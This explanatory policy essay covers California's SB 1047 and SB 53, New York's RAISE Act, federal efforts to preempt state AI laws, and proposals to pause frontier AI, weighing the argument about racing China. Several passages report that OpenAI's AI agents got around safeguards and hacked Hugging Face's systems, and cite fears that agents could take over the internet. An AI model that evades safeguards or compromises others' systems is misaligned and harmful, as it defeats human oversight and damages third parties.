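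Industry groups varied in how much they used the argument. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from trade associations for software and consumer technology, claimed the bill would weaken national security and send users to "less safe foreign models". The National Venture Capital Association worried about America's "global leadership in AI" in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024). But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) doesn't mention a foreign rival. Eight groups that signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) compared California with Europe, where they thought regulation had held back the technology industry. China was a common theme, but most opponents relied more on open-source software, unclear liability and the case for federal rules.

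### The answers from Wiener and his allies

Senator Scott Wiener replied to OpenAI on the day of its letter. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he said the company had not criticized a single provision, and that the bill asked AI companies to carry out safety tests they had already promised. This was mostly fair, since Kwon had objected to state agencies enforcing the bill but not to any of the tests. The Assembly committee had also written in June that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures "these developers already claim to implement".

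If the companies were already doing the tests, a law requiring those tests should not have slowed the companies much. A developer could answer that it can revise a voluntary promise when a test turns out to be useless, but can be sued for breaking a law. That is a real drawback, but a company can also revise a promise because a competitor is about to release a better model, which is a good reason to have a law.

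Wiener's allies also made a national security argument for the bill. His office cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that without safeguards "the nation's security could be seriously harmed" and AI's benefits "derailed". On this view, a serious accident could reduce the United States' lead more than testing would. That is plausible, but the sponsors had no estimate of the damage, just as the opponents had none of the delay.

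The call for federal rules had a practical weakness, since Congress was not close to passing any. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, complained that members of Congress were "mired in gridlock" while trying to block a state from acting (Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*). Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported, but none sounded like a substitute for SB 1047. By his description, they would have backed a federal safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education.

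### The veto message

The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 9, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill then went to Newsom for a decision.

Newsom (2024) does not mention China or any other rival in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected mainly that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill treated a large model's most basic uses as strictly as its risky ones, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

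Newsom came closest to the race argument when he noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing "I disagree" to people who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

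Some supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that a bill covering smaller models as well would have been more likely to get a veto. Newsom's later signing of SB 53 strongly supports Mowshowitz's view. SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it concentrates even more on the largest developers. Newsom's defenders could say that a disclosure law like SB 53 promises less and so creates less false security. Even so, SB 1047's focus on size was probably not the deciding reason for the veto.

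The burden on developers is a more likely explanation. SB 53 left out the ban on risky releases, the audits and the very large fines, the parts of SB 1047 that companies had most reason to fear. Google, Meta and OpenAI had campaigned against the 2024 bill, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted, and so had senior members of Newsom's party, including Nancy Pelosi. Worry about China may have been part of what Newsom meant by innovation, and what lobbyists told him is not publicly known. But he did not use the race argument publicly, though it would have been easy to do so. Zoe Lofgren didn't use it either when she praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She said that rules should rest on data and come from the federal government.

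### Why the argument did not stop SB 53

OpenAI's language about China became stronger in 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) told Newsom that state rules that burdened American companies would benefit those in the "communist-led People's Republic of China." He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace industry.

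But Lehane asked only that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not ask for a veto or name SB 53. A company willing to follow European rules can hardly have thought that every safety rule would hand the race to China, so his complaint was about having to comply with several sets of rules. The final law partly met his request. It lets state officials accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict, but not with the European code.

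SB 53's weaker duties are probably the main reason it survived. In June 2024, the Assembly committee listed 19 organizations opposing SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists five opponents and four more groups that would drop their opposition if legislators amended the bill further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

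Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and other large developers already did, and contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued for the bill on the grounds that, without common rules, competition among companies with increasingly powerful models might lead them to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. Anthropic's support meant that a governor worried about driving AI companies away could point to one that wanted the bill.

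After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The report, published in June 2025, recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built SB 53 around them. This met Newsom's demand for an evidence-based approach and would have made another veto awkward.

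However, he did not follow all of the report's advice. The report cautioned against rules based on a developer's size, because small companies can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Three trade groups quoted this passage in their letter on SB 53. They used a Chinese competitor to argue that the bill should cover more developers, which is nearly the reverse of the usual race argument.

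The votes suggest that legislators' views had changed less than Newsom's. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8, one fewer no vote than SB 1047 had received. The legislature was ready to regulate frontier models in both years, but the bill it sent Newsom in 2025 required much less of the companies.

Hochul's decision was easier because California had acted first. She could present the amended RAISE Act as matching California's law, which weakened the complaint that every state was writing its own rules. She signed it despite federal pressure, little more than a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

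### What legislators cut

Wiener had softened SB 1047 before the veto. By August 2024 he had replaced a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member board. The committee had earlier narrowed the shutdown requirement to copies of a model that the developer controls, in response to a technical objection rather than one about foreign competition. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build a permanent off switch into models they gave away.

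SB 53 lost more. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025. The audits would not have begun until 2030, and legislators had removed the requirement by September. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, so an outside tester who reports a danger does not have the same protection as an employee. Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of the models they use internally and instead send confidential summaries to the state.

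The committee said these changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The letters it quotes mostly raise concerns about trade secrets, vague definitions, duplicate whistleblower rules and fines for paperwork errors. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes one group, the Chamber of Progress, as warning that the bill could push AI development "out of state or abroad", but the group named no country. Competitiveness may have given the companies' requests more weight, but it was not the recorded reason for any particular cut.

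New York's cuts were similar. The bill legislators first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The amended version lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on releasing such models. Hochul said she wanted consistency with California, which also suited the companies.

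Illinois revived the idea of audits in 2026 when it passed SB 315, the first state law to require outside safety auditors for frontier developers.

### The laws in 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so only SB 53 could have slowed AI developers by December 2026.

There is no public evidence that SB 53 has delayed a model. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra during the law's first year, so the law clearly did not stop frontier releases, though it could still have delayed them by a few weeks. Abiri would expect little delay, since he doubts that rules slow developers much in general. But SB 53 is an easy test of that view because it mostly requires large companies to publish things that many of them already published. Its effect on release dates is therefore weak evidence of how much SB 1047's audits and release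 ban would have slowed developers.

California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first year and $2 million a year after that, but there are no comparable public figures for developers. The state's first annual reports, due after January 1, 2027, will cover safety incidents and whistleblowers, not any delays the law causes. State officials must also begin advising legislators on whether the law's computing threshold still makes sense, since more efficient training could let a dangerous model fall below it.

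The lawmakers who wrote these laws do not seem to think the laws have slowed the industry enough. In 2026 Senator Scott Wiener, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, asked the leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. Wiener's office said in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* that they acted after reports that OpenAI's AI agents had got around safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

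## The federal attempt to stop states from regulating AI, 2025–2026

While California and New York were writing their frontier safety laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop every state from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz and later President Trump argued that state rules would hold American companies back in a race with China. Congress rejected the idea twice in 2025, and Trump then tried to achieve part of it by executive order. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

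### The "Winning the AI Race" hearing

Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing under that title on May 8, 2025. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data center company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Cruz said in his opening statement that "America has to beat China in the AI race," according to *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press.

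Cruz wanted Congress to treat AI as it had treated the early internet. He said Congress had passed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce. The original moratorium lasted three years, and Congress later renewed it. He also said California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but only Newsom's veto had stopped it.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, connected state laws to China most directly. She said the American lead had shrunk to about six months while states such as California and Texas considered burdensome rules. She asked Altman how a patchwork of such rules would affect competitiveness. "I think it would be quite bad," he said, adding that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Lummis asked whether any witness disagreed, and none did. Intrator added that a company could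 spend heavily on a data center and then find that the state's rules prevented it from fully using it.

The witnesses did not name a state law that had delayed a model, or estimate how much delay state laws would cause. Altman's best example came from Europe, where OpenAI often launches products some months late because of what he called a "long process". Those late launches do hurt European users, but they don't delay the development of the underlying model.

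Their other answers suggest that state AI laws were not their most urgent problem. Senator Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each of them what they needed from the government to win, in about five words. They mentioned electricians, education, supply chains, large construction projects and policies to help them "run faster", but not relief from state AI laws. Smith said later that Microsoft's biggest permitting problem was a federal wetlands permit, which took 18 to 24 months. The company typically got its state and local permits in six to nine months.

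Democrats on the committee accepted that there was a race and argued about how to win it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, thought technical standards would help companies move faster, as shared protocols had on the early internet. Su, Intrator and Smith agreed that the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set those standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it." Brian Schatz of Hawaii said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval before release. He also said "we need to understand what we're racing for", which for him included American values.

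Other Democrats raised harms that had little to do with China. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wanted companies to test algorithms for bias before using them to decide on mortgages and job applications. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota talked about deepfakes, which are fake videos and recordings made with AI, and described a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses, led by the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Chris Coons. She also mentioned a Grammy-nominated musician from her state who was worried about digital copies.

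Cruz saved his main proposal for the last question, when he asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on state AI regulation, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach, and the other witnesses broadly agreed. The hearing then ended, so no Democrat responded to it there.

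### From a moratorium to a condition on grants

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which passed the House that month. According to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, the moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. The White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also supported it.

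Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. A plain ban on state AI laws would have been vulnerable under that rule. On June 5 the Commerce Committee released a version that would have given states a share of $500 million in new broadband grants only if they did not regulate AI for ten years, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* explains.

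This may have solved the procedural problem, but it gave senators another reason to object. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans disliked putting popular internet grants at risk and some thought their own states had valuable AI laws. Opponents outside Congress included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

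Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, argued that the Senate text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. She then abandoned it, saying that it would still leave children and creative artists exposed and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states'. She, Cantwell, Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025.

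The 99-1 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision after the compromise failed. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that the one vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill. Republicans held 53 seats and could expect no help from Democrats, so four defections were enough to defeat Cruz. He had already lost before the vote because a handful of Republicans refused to go along.

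### The arguments that won in the Senate

Those Republicans said the moratorium would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn's reasons probably affected the timing most, because the deal collapsed when she withdrew. Children's safety, privacy and artists' rights were also hard for her colleagues to dismiss, since some states already had laws on them and the moratorium would not have replaced those laws with a federal one.

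The accounts of the vote do not report any senator arguing that China was far behind or that state laws would delay American companies only slightly. The moratorium's opponents did not need to show either, because they could want the United States to win and still refuse to give up a working state law for an advantage that nobody had measured. They mostly gave other concerns more weight than the race argument, rather than rebutting it. Cantwell expressed both ideas in her statement after the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, saying that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws" and that the result would allow work on a federal framework to speed up American leadership.

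In explaining the defeat, Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". As Newser points out, he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it. China's government may well have wanted the moratorium to fail, but that would not explain why 17 Republican governors also opposed it.

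### The defense bill

By November 2025, Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly urged them to add it, warning that China would otherwise easily catch up. Members of both parties objected again, and the final bill left preemption out. The defense bill was a natural place for a national security argument, but the old objections still applied because Republicans had not yet agreed on federal rules to replace the state ones.

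That month the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The hearing never produced an estimate of what state laws cost. CCIA did, but its estimate measures revenue, and a country can collect more tax from AI without moving further ahead of China.

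### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, with Cruz standing beside him. The order followed months of lobbying by AI companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order to Limit State-Level AI Regulations* (2025). Trump said that "there's only going to be one winner" and that investment would disappear if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states" (ClickOrlando, *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*, 2025). He said companies should not have to go to California, New York or Illinois for approval (Hendrix, *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation*, 2025). He also said, "China is unified because they have one vote and that's President Xi" (NewsNation, *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*).

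Trump's description did not fit California's SB 53, which does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. His comparison with China also supports having a single regulator but not weak regulation. Chinese companies do deal with one central government, but it requires security assessments like the one that delayed Baidu's chatbot.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more explicit about the race than Executive Order 14179. It describes the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and adds that, to win, companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation". It does not name China or estimate any delay. Trump made three complaints about state laws. He said that 50 sets of rules were hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that some states were regulating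 beyond their borders. His third complaint, which does not depend on competition with China, was that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The attorney general had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
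- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in the federal broadband program, the part not needed for building networks.
- Other agencies had to consider making their grants conditional too. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while it received the money.
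- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to consider whether federal rules could override state ones.

Trump's order revived the threat to broadband money five months after the Senate removed it, this time without needing a Senate vote. Under the order, the condition applies only as far as federal law allows.

He also told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft could not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or how states buy and use AI. The child safety exception answered one of Blackburn's objections, and the data center exception left zoning to cities like Chandler, despite Sinema's warning. But the exceptions apply only to the draft law, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or the commerce secretary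 from calling one onerous.

### Lawsuits, grants and Colorado's retreat

The order's legal theories were still mostly untested a year later. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote days after Trump signed it that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Trump had asked for a finished statement within 90 days, and by then more than six months had passed. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law.

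The effect of the threat to grants is harder to judge. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), an account of the year's federal efforts from late November, mentions no state that has lost money, which is only weak evidence that none has. The threat can also work without being carried out, if legislators drop an AI bill for fear of losing their state's broadband money.

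Colorado may have given way to the pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The administration thus got much of what it wanted before any court had ruled on the suits.

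Colorado officials already had doubts about the law before Trump's order, however. Polis expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date. The lawsuits probably strengthened people who already wanted a weaker law. Even if the lawsuits were decisive, they changed the law by creating a risk that the state would lose in court. The race argument had helped justify the order behind the federal campaign, but state legislators could worry about an expensive lawsuit without considering China at all.

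New York and Illinois still enacted frontier safety laws after the order, though Hochul first weakened New York's to match California's. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, even though CCIA had asked him to veto it and warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment".

These bills all reached a governor. A sponsor who narrows or withdraws a bill after a call from Washington doesn't have to say why, so the order may have had more influence in committee than the list of signed laws suggests. Many bills could have been affected this way, since CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

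### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

Supporters of preemption in Congress gradually accepted that they would have to offer something in return. On March 20, 2026, the White House began by proposing a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection".

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in June with a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), instead of the ten House Republicans had wanted in 2025. It would also have required the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year during that time (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections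 for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23 the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the June draft. The bill uses the same computing threshold as California's law. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of the California and New York laws, so the bill would preempt state law in the areas where those two states had acted. States would keep their power to protect minors and to regulate businesses that use AI.

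In September 2026, Senate negotiators were reported to be considering a draft bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for much stricter federal rules. Companies would owe the public a duty of care, and the government could block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Sixteen months earlier, at the May 2025 hearing, Altman had said that a heavy-handed system of approval before release would be "disastrous".

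None of these proposals had become law by December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The proposed bargain then became even more favorable to the states. On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she calls "floor preemption". Federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

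*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democrats have little reason to pass a bill that takes too much power from the states, and Trump can veto one that leaves them more than he wants. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would give companies much less uniformity than they asked for at the 2025 hearing, because they would still have to follow the strictest state. Companies and states would probably go to court over which state laws count as more protective than the floor.

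## Calls to slow frontier AI and the reply that China would not

The state laws and most of the federal bills on frontier models would change how companies develop them, but not how fast. Other people want development to slow or stop. The usual reply is that China would carry on regardless. That reply deserves more weight here than in a rezoning dispute, because an American company couldn't escape a national halt by moving to another state, whereas a developer can take a rejected data center to the next county.

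### Calls for a halt, 2023 to 2026

The best-known early call to slow frontier AI came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies did. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a competitor, xAI, the same year.

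Dario Amodei of Anthropic used the race argument that year when he told senators that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. He later gave a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This reason does not depend on China, and it gets weaker as models improve.

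In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. It did not specify who would enforce the ban or how China would come to join it. The companies did not take up the idea. Six weeks later, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in written testimony that the Biden administration had done too little to extend America's lead (Chhabra 2025).

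Senator Bernie Sanders addressed China more directly with his April 2026 panel. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute criticized the panel because two of the speakers were Chinese scholars with government ties. There was reason for caution, since China would gain if Americans slowed down in the mistaken belief that it was not racing. But anyone who wants a joint pause will have to talk to people the Chinese government trusts, most of whom will have ties to it.

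On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings. If the plaintiffs won, the court would impose the one-sided halt that proponents of the race argument warn about, because all the defendants are American and the court has no power over laboratories in China.

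### Company leaders ask to slow down

By the time of the lawsuit, several of the defendants' leaders had asked for a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Amodei was among them. The AI Daily Brief reported that critics called the signatories naive about China and asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop on its own.

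In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reposted Fortune newsletter. The pause was short, but OpenAI did not wait for China, or even its American competitors, to pause too.

Amodei published his own call on September 12. He gave two reasons for changing his mind since 2023. The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable and no better behaved could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

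His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and so did Musk.

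President Trump answered a day later, at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen."

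That last remark makes it hard to treat China as Trump's deciding reason, because a president who thinks the harms will not happen has no reason to slow AI down, whatever China does. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. The leading company does gain if a slowdown keeps every company in its current place. But that self-interest is an argument for having a government police the industry, and Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse.

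Amodei's plan drew criticism from both sides of the rivalry. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) used the race argument against Amodei, who had often made it himself. According to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Global Times objected to his claim that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" and to the restrictions he wanted on China. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the complaint points to a real difficulty. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to deny it advanced chips, so Chinese leaders could see the offer as a request to accept second place.

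### The choice as a two-player game

A simple game shows when the reply about China works. In it, the United States and China each decide whether to race or slow down. A country that races alone gains 10 points, and the country it leaves behind loses 10. If both race, neither expects to gain on the other. Racing also creates a risk that people lose control of AI, which would hurt both countries equally. The risk is 10% if one country races, 15% if both do, and zero if both slow down.

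The numbers are only illustrative. The table shows the American results under three views of how bad losing control would be. China's results mirror them.

| | Losing control costs 40 | Losing control costs 160 | Losing control costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US races, China slows | 6 | −6 | −20 |
| US slows, China races | −14 | −26 | −40 |
| Both race | −6 | −24 | −45 |

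If losing control is scored as a loss of 40, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 6 instead of 0 if China slows, and −6 instead of −14 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and end up at −6, although both would have preferred to slow down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a country that pauses alone ends up worse off.

At a cost of 160, each country's best choice depends on what the other does. If China slows down, the United States would rather slow down too, because the danger of racing alone outweighs the prize. If China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing, so a one-sided pause still fails. A joint pause can hold because neither country wants to break it, but each needs to know that the other has really stopped.

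At 300, the race argument fails completely. The United States should slow down even if China does not, because joining the race would add more danger than the country would avoid by not coming second.

With these numbers, the answer changes at costs of 100 and 200. A government's column depends on how it weighs losing control against coming second, which is mostly a judgment about AI rather than about China. The doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe differ on the same point. People who expect the winner to keep control of superintelligence belong near the left of the table, and those who expect extinction belong on the right. Amadori and colleagues also describe a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over many jobs without giving any country overwhelming power. On that view, the prize and the danger are both smaller, and there is less reason to hurry.

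Verification can help even in the first column. A country that cheats in secret gains 6, but if inspectors catch it before it builds a lead, the other country starts racing again and both get −6, which removes the temptation to cheat. But inspectors would have to detect cheating faster than a lead can grow, which becomes difficult if AI systems take over AI research.

Both governments must also see the danger for either to slow down. If only American leaders saw it, China would race and the best American reply would be to race as well, and the same is true the other way round. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "better dead than Red".

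The table leaves out war, which Rendall and colleagues count as a separate danger. A race could push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, or lead one to attack before the other gets too far ahead. They doubt that either country would attack over data centers while its leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But a risk of war makes racing less attractive, and so favors a joint pause.

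The table also leaves out partial slowdowns. A country that is well ahead can slow somewhat and still be first, as Aschenbrenner argued. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the usual safety demands would reduce America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power by perhaps 1% or 2%. That is a rough guess by a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, and it covers safety rules, not the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. But it quantifies the delay, which officials who invoke China have seldom done.

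### How a joint pause could be checked

In a report on AI that improves itself, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls such an agreement an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race can't slow down. Analysts at Fudan University, in Shanghai, described the reasoning in Anthropic's report as pragmatic and concluded that a pause would not last unless both the United States and China took part.

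Data centers may be the easiest thing to inspect. Continuations, a blog whose author signed the 2025 statement, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new capacity they build. The author admits that the two countries do not trust each other, but replies that the United States and the Soviet Union did not either. A gigawatt site is hard to hide because it needs a very large power supply and takes a year or more to build. Such a limit would also give residents who oppose data centers some of what they want, though their reasons are different.

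A limit on data centers could delay superintelligence without preventing it, because computing power is only one ingredient. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on development fail, because whoever builds superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to keep control of it.

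The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes a middle position. It finds "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies and says nobody should slow progress lightly. But it favors preparing the option now, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centers.

### What China is racing for

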